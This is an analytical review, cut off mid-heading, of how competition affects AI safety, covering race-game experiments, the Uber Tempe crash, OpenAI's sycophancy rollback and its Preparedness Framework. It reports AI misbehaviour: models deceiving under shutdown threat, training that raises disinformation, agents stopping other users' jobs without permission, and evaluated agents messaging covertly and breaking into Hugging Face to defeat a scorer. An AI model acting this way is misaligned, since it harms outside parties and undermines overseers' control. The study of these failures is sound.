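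The model does not work as intended for some inputs. Gan assumes that racing companies spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research, then looks for a value of *κ* that would make them choose this. No such value exists if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, and keeping *κ* at its original value then makes the companies race even faster. There is also no such value if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because the companies then have so little to fear that they would go faster than Gan assumed even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, below this limit, though Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

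Fitting *κ* also limits what the model can establish about real companies. Both the 50 percent speed at which companies race and the high level of danger are assumptions. Gan concludes from them that the contest matters a great deal, because the other pressures cannot explain why companies would race that fast when the danger is so high. If companies underestimate the danger, however, they might go just as fast with a much weaker contest. To estimate the contest's strength independently, researchers would need to observe how much business a company gains by releasing an AI model a month before its rivals, or how its research spending changes when a competitor catches up.

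## Experiments with people and AI systems in competition

The mathematical models assume that developers work out their best move. Experimenters can test what people and AI systems actually do when speed is rewarded and safety requires a sacrifice. To measure the effect of competition, they must compare behaviour with and without a rival, but the experiment that most resembles an AI race did not include that comparison.

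### A race between pairs of strangers

In July 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies, and put them in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, for an expected length of nine rounds.

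Unsafe choices also earned more points in each round. Whoever had gone further at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split it. But only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which made them lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, someone who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of a setback.

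Each player has an incentive to take a risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that single choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points. But if both always choose Unsafe, they tie again and can expect only about 7 points each. With a maximum of 60 percent they can expect 27, which still leaves both worse off than if they had always chosen Safe. With a maximum of 10 percent they can expect 61, slightly more than from always choosing Safe, so they have little reason to regret racing.

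Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time when it was 90 percent.

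The researchers added the 10 percent version later, and players in it chose Unsafe more often, 64.0 percent of the time. This may partly reflect who was playing, because the three versions ran on different dates and 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference in Unsafe choices was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

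The study's best-known findings come from exploratory analyses, not planned in advance, of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. In the most detailed models, the coefficient for this effect was about 0.6, an odds ratio of about 1.8. A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival would have about a 65 percent chance after an Unsafe one. In the type of model the researchers had registered beforehand, the coefficient was only 0.28, an odds ratio of 1.3, and narrowly missed statistical significance.

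The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. In one model, each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. The effect was no longer significant when the model left out players' first-round choices. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, players further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

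Fernández Domingos and Han caution that even the response to a rival's move may not be purely causal, since the rival's move depends partly on what the player did earlier. Still, the pattern fits Fudenberg and Koh's idea that a firm that speeds up may provoke its rival into doing the same. It also suggests that restraint can spread, because players were less likely to choose Unsafe after their rival chose Safe.

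A more basic limitation is that competition was the same in every version of the game. Everyone had one rival, the same prize and the same advantage from Unsafe development. The study therefore shows how people behave in a race, but not how much competition changes their behavior. Someone developing the technology alone might also have chosen Unsafe quite often, since it paid more in each round.

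Players can also behave very differently under the same incentives. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play this game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models. So knowing the structure of a race is not enough to predict how safely it will go.

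These percentages don't measure how much weight each model gives to safety, because a model can make a plausible move without tracking the state of the race. When Pham and colleagues tested another, smaller model on its understanding of the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time.

### Comparisons with and without competition

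A much larger project included the missing comparison, although it studied moral behaviour in general. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked 45 research teams to design their own experiments, each with a competitive version and a control version. About half of the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured donations to charity or generosity towards other participants. Across 18,123 people, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person in the competitive version would behave worse than one in the control version about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect.

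The results varied widely between designs. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Huber and colleagues estimated, competition would improve behaviour in roughly 30 percent of such experiments. This makes it risky to draw a general conclusion from any single game, including the AI race.

Researchers have made similar comparisons with AI systems by varying the models' instructions. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), AI debaters became boastful, inflammatory and aggressive when their instructions stressed competition, and showed little of this otherwise. But *Lying to Win* (2026) found that framing a game as one to win or lose was not enough to make models deceive. Two of them began to deceive when the researchers threatened them with shutdown, one in 27 percent of cases and the other in 42 percent. Both experiments changed only a few sentences of instructions, whereas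 a company under competitive pressure can also change how it trains its models.

### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied such training with two small language models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 customers simulated by another AI model chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitch. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' reasons. Throughout, El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

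The paper's abstract reports a 6.3 percent gain in sales with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The sales and vote pairs each combine figures from different training runs. The table below uses only runs with text feedback and matches each gain with the harm from the same run.

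| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

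Disinformation rose in most of these runs, though usually from a low level, and fell in Llama's social media posts. Another AI model judged which messages were harmful and agreed with human labels in 88 of 100 examples. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misleading sales claims still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average.

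The false claims would be accidents under the 2016 definition, because nobody wanted them and they came from an objective function that rewarded the audience's approval whether or not the claims were true. OpenAI's flattering model similarly came partly from rewarding users' approval. If a company saw these results and still trained its sales model the same way, the false claims would be like the vases broken by the robot with a known fault.

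Fixing one system could probably remove much of this harm, for example by checking for false claims during training and penalising them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) provides modest evidence that training can help. Teaching one model to be honest reduced its rate of deception from 21 percent to 17 or 18 percent, while teaching it to favour the business raised the rate to between 23 and 25 percent.

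Fixing the problem might not reduce the company's sales much, either. The judge flagged only 2.6 percent of the trained Llama model's sales pitches as misleading. Even if all of those pitches had won their contests instead of half, they would explain only 1.3 points of the model's 5.9-point gain. Unless the judge missed many false claims, an honest version of the model would keep most of that gain. Competition would then be a weak excuse for not fixing the problem, although a company would still have to look for it.

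*Moloch's Bargain* also doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because every trial had two competing messages. A monopolist that trained a model to sell as much as possible might get the same false claims. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), bargaining agents trained only to get a good deal became deceptive, even though nobody had rewarded deception itself. Rivalry may give a company a stronger reason to train a model for sales, but neither experiment studied that decision.

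### Separate agents for separate users

Harm can also arise between AI systems that each work for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving several users who share a limited resource. Either one AI agent, the coordinator, served all the users, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight on a shared computing budget too small for all of them. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a coordinator using the same model achieved 64 percent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent.

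Much of this had little to do with aggressive competition. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs in which this happened usually produced a better total result for the group, even when individual users were worse off.

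In another setting, the agents arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94 percent of completed team runs, someone sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it reached that agent's working context in time in only 47 to 67 percent of runs.

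Unlike the race game, this experiment varied the structure by replacing one shared agent with many separate ones. This also changed what information the agents had, because the shared agent saw every user's request from the start. The gap in performance therefore combines the effects of divided loyalties and poor communication.

Whether these failures are accidents in the 2016 sense depends on what counts as the system. The whole arrangement of agents, messages and booking software fits that sense, because it was clearly poorly designed and the harm was unintended. The answer is less clear for a single agent, which may be doing exactly what its designers wanted when it spends the budget on its own user's jobs.

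Changing one agent would often achieve little, because an agent that leaves some of the budget unspent cannot stop the others from wasting it. The remedies that worked best changed the rules for every agent or the software the agents shared. When the ordering system blocked an agent from checking out until it had read its messages, 73 percent of Opus 5's previously failed runs succeeded, compared with 46 percent when Paliskara and colleagues just ran them again. In a third setting, a fully booked clinic with urgent patients, the researchers gave every agent stricter booking instructions, and Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent.

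These are still technical fixes, and one engineer could make some of them in an afternoon. But they require someone to be in charge of the shared system. A hospital can give every booking agent the same instructions, whereas nobody has that authority over agents that belong to different companies and interact on the open internet.

Another experiment shows that a group can fail even when each agent's behaviour looks reasonable. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to split between two services, and a group completed all eight available jobs only if at least six chose one service and at least two chose the other. Groups did better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. For two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both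 cases, so an engineer examining one agent at a time would have had trouble finding the fault.

### From small games to AI companies

The people in the race game could earn a bonus of at most £5 and knew the exact risk of a setback. An AI company's managers may have billions at stake and only a rough idea of the danger. They also answer to boards, customers and courts, which might make them more careful than the players. But a setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas much of the harm from a real developer's risks can fall on other people, which might make developers less careful. Because companies could be either more or less careful than the players, the 56 percent of Unsafe choices does not indicate how often companies cut corners.

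The tendency to copy a rival's last move is more likely to carry over to companies, because experimenters have found similar behaviour in many other repeated games. How strongly a company would react is less certain, because its staff can spend weeks debating whether a competitor's launch requires a response, whereas the players had two minutes for each decision.

The simulated markets of *Moloch's Bargain* are closer to real products in one respect. Real people comparing sales pitches from the trained and untrained versions of the Llama model chose the trained version's 56.2 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers had. But they only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. Customers who pay for a silicone phone case and receive a plastic one can return it, complain or sue, and a company that expects this has a reason to check its claims. Some suppliers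 also restrict this kind of training. OpenAI's service blocked El and Zou from training one of its models on election material, though they found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

*Worse Together* tested models that companies were already selling on tasks that people might well give them, so its results are fairly direct evidence of what can go wrong after release. They don't explain why a developer would release such agents before testing them together. None of these experiments studied real release decisions by the people who make them while varying only a rival's launch date.

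## What investigations of real failures found about incentives

Investigators of a real failure can read the emails and question the people who made the decisions. The fullest record is of the crash that Zwetsloot and Dafoe used as their example. At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Twenty months later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

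### What the car detected, and when

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own sensors and software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | Path it predicted for her |
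|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
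| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg early, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it missed that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. The software's designers also hadn't accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them.

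Two automatic systems could have braked. One was Uber's own software, which waited one second after recognising an emergency, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to act. It then braked hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. On Mill Avenue the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

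Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off, as it always was when Uber's software was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems could not safely run together. The systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent 34 percent of the drive looking down. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the collision. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second operator in each car.

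### Three explanations of the crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe recalled in their essay that the first commentators blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision system. The two rejected this explanation because the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Volvo's braking system probably would have prevented it. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, the system avoided her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

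It is not true of Uber's software, which recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also limited how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking immediately within those limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. So the early commentators were partly right. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds ahead and stopped the car in time.

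Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own explanation was that the engineers were under pressure. They wrote that the engineers had turned off emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and that they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who might close the unit. Their phrase "dangerous trade-offs with safety" also appears in a 2018 investigation by Business Insider, whose reporters interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal documents.

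According to those documents, a member of the product team asked engineers in November 2017 to aim for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a big demonstration. Two days later, several engineers said they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. Managers were also planning to take the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, for a ride the following April. Directors in the unit earned around a million dollars a year and stood to lose their jobs if he closed it.

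The timing is suggestive, but the engineers' email gave a different reason. They thought sudden manoeuvres were dangerous in real traffic if the operator did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention. The worry had some basis. Uber's records for the previous 18 months list 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended Uber's car, though the NTSB did not report how many of these followed sudden braking. A blog post on the investigation, *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, argues that the system braked too often for Uber to have left it on. If so, the engineers might well have turned it off even without a demonstration planned for the chief executive.

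The evidence about incentives is better on why Uber was testing such a car at 45 mph with a single operator. Uber told the NTSB that moving to one operator had allowed it to put more test vehicles on the road. Business Insider's sources likewise said the change let Uber log more miles, which the whole industry treated as a measure of progress. Uber admitted in a safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Some employees also earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, though Uber said this applied to only a few people and that it had since ended the practice.

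Uber was also far behind its competitors. Another Business Insider article, citing The New York Times, reported that Uber's cars struggled to travel 13 miles between interventions by the operator. In California in 2017, Waymo reported more than 5,500 miles per intervention and General Motors about 1,200. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reported that Uber had reduced some precautions while its cars were failing more often than competitors' cars. This fits the idea that companies take more risks when they fall behind. But bad management could also make a company fall behind and cause crashes, even without competitive pressure. Several employees who spoke to Business Insider described such mismanagement, saying that teams did not know which features other teams had disabled.

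The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor assessment of risk, its weak supervision of operators, and its lack of measures against the complacency that sets in when people monitor a machine that usually works. The board attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving unit had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager, and it followed its drug-testing policy only sporadically. The board also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of self-driving tests.

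Some critics thought this order should be reversed. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, agrees with the board that the loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many routine trips, but objects that it still named the operator as the probable cause. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasised the company's role more than the formal wording does. He called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). In Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture*, he described the failures of the software and the operator as symptoms of a deeper problem.

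The NTSB's report does not support the claim about competition, since none of its 19 findings concerns rivals, bonuses, the chief executive's ride or the fear of closure. That claim rests on journalism, mostly on accounts from unnamed employees. The NTSB did not reject the claim either. It traced the crash to Uber's poor safety culture but did not try to explain what caused that culture.

The report supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broader advice to look beyond the last step before a harm, since the board traced the causes back to the company's organisation and the state's lack of rules. But board member Bruce Landsberg argued in a separate statement that Uber dropped the second operator because testing had gone so well, which he called complacency. That explanation does not depend on competition. He also said the crash "was not an accident", because it was predictable. It was an accident by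 the definition in the 2016 paper's abstract, since nobody wanted it and the software was badly designed.

The best-supported technical fix is to leave Volvo's braking system on. Uber did this when it resumed testing in December 2018, after changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system should have priority. The obstacle was real, but engineers removed it within nine months once they had a strong reason to.

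States could have changed the incentives by making permission to test depend on proper supervision of the car. In July 2018, Pennsylvania published guidance that asked for a second operator, or a single one with enhanced training, at speeds above 25 mph. Although the scheme was voluntary, all six companies testing there applied, and all used two operators. State officials thought companies wanted the permit because it served as a stamp of approval. A second operator in Tempe might have noticed Herzberg or told Vasquez to put her phone away, but nobody can simulate that the way Volvo simulated its brakes. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had measured how well state rules work.

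### Raji and Dobbe's cases

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe of the AI Now Institute asked how well the 2016 problems describe failures like this one. They matched three of the five problems to real cases and looked for causes that the problems don't cover.

Raji and Dobbe use Uber and Tesla to illustrate safe exploration, because both companies collected data on public roads to improve their systems. This describes the companies well, but Amodei and colleagues meant a system that tries unfamiliar actions to learn. Uber's car was running the same version of the software as the rest of the fleet, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it was experimenting. Its failure came from a poor model of how pedestrians behave. Raji and Dobbe also overstate the official finding when they write that the NTSB declared safety culture the cause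 of the crash, because the board listed it as a contributing factor.

The Tesla crash fits less well. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Model S using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a truck, killing the car's driver. The system had not distinguished the truck's white side from the sky. Tesla had already sold the car, so distributional shift may be the better match among the 2016 problems. Raji and Dobbe point out that the driver relied too heavily on the automation. Tesla's software judged whether drivers were paying attention by how they handled the steering wheel, which the NTSB found ineffective.

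A better check on the driver's attention is therefore the obvious technical fix. In 2017 the NTSB recommended such a check to six manufacturers, and most responded with plans. A regulator could have changed the incentives by making the check a condition of sale, so that no manufacturer lost customers by repeatedly reminding them to pay attention. However, there is little evidence that these incentives mattered. The NTSB again found inattention and overreliance on automation in a January 2018 crash in Culver City, California, but that was only a few months after the recommendation. Raji and Dobbe's account also gives no sign that competition affected how Tesla designed its check.

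For negative side effects, they chose the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix gave contestants a large set of subscribers' ratings with the names removed. Researchers then showed how to identify people in the data, and subscribers sued. This is a poor example of a side effect in the 2016 sense, because the harm came from publishing the data, not from the recommendation system's behavior. Amodei and colleagues had listed privacy among the topics they left to others.

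The Netflix case is a much better example of an externality, since Netflix stood to gain from more accurate recommendations while its subscribers lost privacy. It is also the clearest of Raji and Dobbe's cases on incentives. American law gives unusually strong protection to records of what people watch, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest after the lawsuit. Raji and Dobbe contrast this with screen addiction, where companies face less legal risk and, in their view, have changed little. The comparison is loose, because addiction is harder to prove and is closer to the core of the business. Netflix could have tried a technical fix, keeping the data on its own computers and letting contestants submit programs to run there. The work on identifying subscribers shows that removing names was not enough to protect them, but it doesn't show that this alternative would have protected them.

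Raji and Dobbe's example of scalable oversight is the Oncology Expert Advisor, a tool for recommending cancer treatments that the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston built with IBM's Watson system. The centre spent $62 million on it over five years. Raji and Dobbe write that privacy laws kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and published studies. That resembles the 2016 problem, in which designers cannot practically check the real goal and use a signal that is easier to measure. But the obstacle here was access to data. The project ended without any doctor trusting the tool enough to use it on patients, so it was an expensive failure but hardly a harmful accident.

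The dates in Raji and Dobbe's account of why the Houston project failed also conflict. They write that after a breakthrough in 2018, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines based on a drug trial with only four lung cancer patients, that Watson could not learn from so few cases, and that the programme shut down as a result. But the article they cite for the shutdown appeared in 2017, before the breakthrough. The drug may illustrate a weakness of Watson, but it cannot explain why the project ended.

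The findings suggest a technical fix, using machine learning where the data suit it. Watson's genomics product, which worked with consistently recorded genetic data, was its most successful launch at the time. A hospital could change the incentives by paying for such a tool only after it performs well in trials with patients. That might have saved much of the $62 million, but the case provides no evidence about whether developers would have built a better tool on those terms.

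The cases show that the 2016 problems leave out factors such as management, drivers' habits and the law. They provide much less evidence about competition. Raji and Dobbe's conclusion that official reports "hardly ever" blame a technical malfunction is too strong for four cases they picked themselves, particularly since at least three of them involved a technical failure.

### The model that flattered its users

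The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a closer match to the 2016 paper, because it led to reward hacking. ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users, began to flatter them, partly because the update added a reward for thumbs-up ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

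OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers were uneasy about it, and later called that the wrong decision. The company had no test for flattery, so nobody there had ignored a bad test result. The testers had noticed something that the metrics didn't measure, and OpenAI went with the metrics.

OpenAI reverted to an earlier version of the model to remove the excessive flattery, which supports the view that the new training had caused it. A test for excessive flattery is the natural technical fix, but whether one would have caught the problem in time depends on how good the test was and what score the company would have accepted.

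Changing who could stop a launch might have worked even without a test. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative. If managers had followed that rule in April, the testers' doubts would probably have delayed the update. But a manager whose success depends on users coming back would still have a reason to discount the testers, because users who enjoy flattery come back. A company can measure the strength of this incentive by comparing how often teams with different targets overrule their testers, but OpenAI's account doesn't include this comparison.

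### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

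OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents a series of hacking exercises, each with a piece of data to capture as proof of success. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages through a shared software store, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had been given exercises that were unintentionally impossible. They worked out how to produce the proof without doing the hacking, but believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and reject it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

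This is also reward hacking, and a more serious case than the boat circling in its lagoon. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly considered one system at a time. Here, some agents risked failing their own exercise by running experiments to collect information for the others, and together they achieved things that none could have done alone.

Properly separating the agents is the technical fix with the most direct support, because they found one another through the store, which had not been built to keep users apart. Checking beforehand that every exercise could be solved might also have helped, since failure seems to have prompted many agents to start their search. Neither step would have removed the agents' willingness to attack an outside company for a better score.

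The investigation provides no evidence on whether competition played a part. The investigators studied the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI's own decisions were largely outside their scope, so they could not say whether the company had hurried the evaluation. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. Those inquiries would still not cover the launch dates and budgets that a structural analyst would want to see.

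Legal liability is one way to change the incentives. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported that month. If the state wins, companies will have a stronger financial reason to contain their agents. So far this is an allegation, and the best support for the remedy comes from elsewhere, in the contest that Netflix cancelled. (OpenAI and other developers also paused some work and changed their policies after the incidents of 2026.)

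Liability may also make companies less willing to let investigators in. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their editing and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators said the report noted any omission that was important to their conclusions.

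Investigators of road and air crashes have a partial solution to this problem. Congress gave the NTSB a mandate to investigate without an invitation, and American law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Uber could therefore help the board understand the crash without having the board's conclusions used against it in those lawsuits. No agency has an equivalent role for AI companies.

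### Hindsight, selection and the missing comparison

Warnings are easier to recognise after a disaster. Days before the Tempe crash, an Uber manager named Robbie Miller emailed senior colleagues that the company's cars were "routinely in accidents" and that a car had been damaged nearly every other day that February. Fortune (2018) reported the leaked email, which now reads like a prediction. But according to Business Insider, software team leaders were hearing about hundreds of problems every week, some of them about the shadows of tree branches. To judge whether managers ignored the warnings because of pressure, one would need to know how they treated similar warnings that were not followed by a crash.

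Memories change too. The employees described pressure at Uber after a woman had died, when many of them were angry with their managers and all of them had a reason to place the blame elsewhere. The engineers' email, the document that gives safety as the reason, is better evidence in this respect because they wrote it months before the crash.

These cases were also investigated only because something went wrong. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and nobody investigated the incentives behind the uneventful trips. The record therefore leaves out companies that took the same shortcuts but were lucky, as well as companies that resisted the same pressure.

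This matters because pressure is so common. Suppose that 20 companies are testing self-driving cars, and 16 of them are under heavy pressure from rivals. Four of those 16 have a fatal crash, and so does one of the other four. That is a quarter of each group, so pressure makes no difference in this example. But an investigator who studies only the crashes will find pressure in four cases out of five, and may conclude that it is the main cause.

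Waymo and General Motors, whose test cars drove farther between interventions, do not provide the missing comparison group. They competed in the same market as Uber, and they differed from it in experience, management and technology as well as in competitive position.

Better data could come from California, which requires every company that tests self-driving cars there to report its crashes and, each year, how often the software hands over control or an operator takes it. By early 2019 the state had approved 62 companies to test with an operator on board. Researchers could check whether a company's crash rate rises in the months after a rival's launch or before a funding deadline. The handover figures are less reliable, because a company can improve them by making its software slower to give up control, which may make the car more dangerous.

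## What AI developers say and do about competition

Outsiders rarely see how an AI company decides when to release a model, but companies publish rules for those decisions and essays defending them. These documents offer some evidence of whether rivals affect safety decisions. Because the companies also want customers, investors and favourable laws, their statements about competition are most convincing when they embarrass the company or when it acts on them to its own disadvantage.

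### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could help a novice create a known biological threat, for example, reaches the level called High, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing the model.

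Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI says it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires of itself if another developer released a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI included the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

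OpenAI's reason is that such a release would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". OpenAI is applying something like the one-agent test to itself. If all of 1,000 would-be attackers can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's safeguards stop none of them, but if only 600 can, removing the safeguards would help the other 400.

This reasoning works better for misuse than for accidents. An attacker needs only one helpful model, but every badly trained model adds another chance of an accident. Suppose a rival releases a system with a 5 percent chance of escaping human control, and OpenAI then releases one that is equally risky. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one system escapes rises from 5 to about 9.8 percent. OpenAI's clause does not distinguish between misuse and accidents, so the condition about overall risk would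 have to prevent the second release.

The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival limits a race. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 5, OpenAI could drop to 6 but not to 4. If the rival had adopted the same clause, it could not use OpenAI's move as a reason to go below 5. But if a third company released a similar system at 2, both could drop to 3, so the least careful developer would in effect set the minimum for everyone.

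Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published the framework. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI takes rivals into account, because a company that only wanted to look careful would have left it out. OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it makes the more routine decision of whether a release's safeguards are sufficient. Neither provision shows that OpenAI has ever weakened a safeguard because of a competitor.

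The same document shows companies borrowing from one another's precautions. OpenAI says in footnotes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel an Anthropic policy, and that it drew partly on Meta's framework in setting its criteria for which capabilities to track.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

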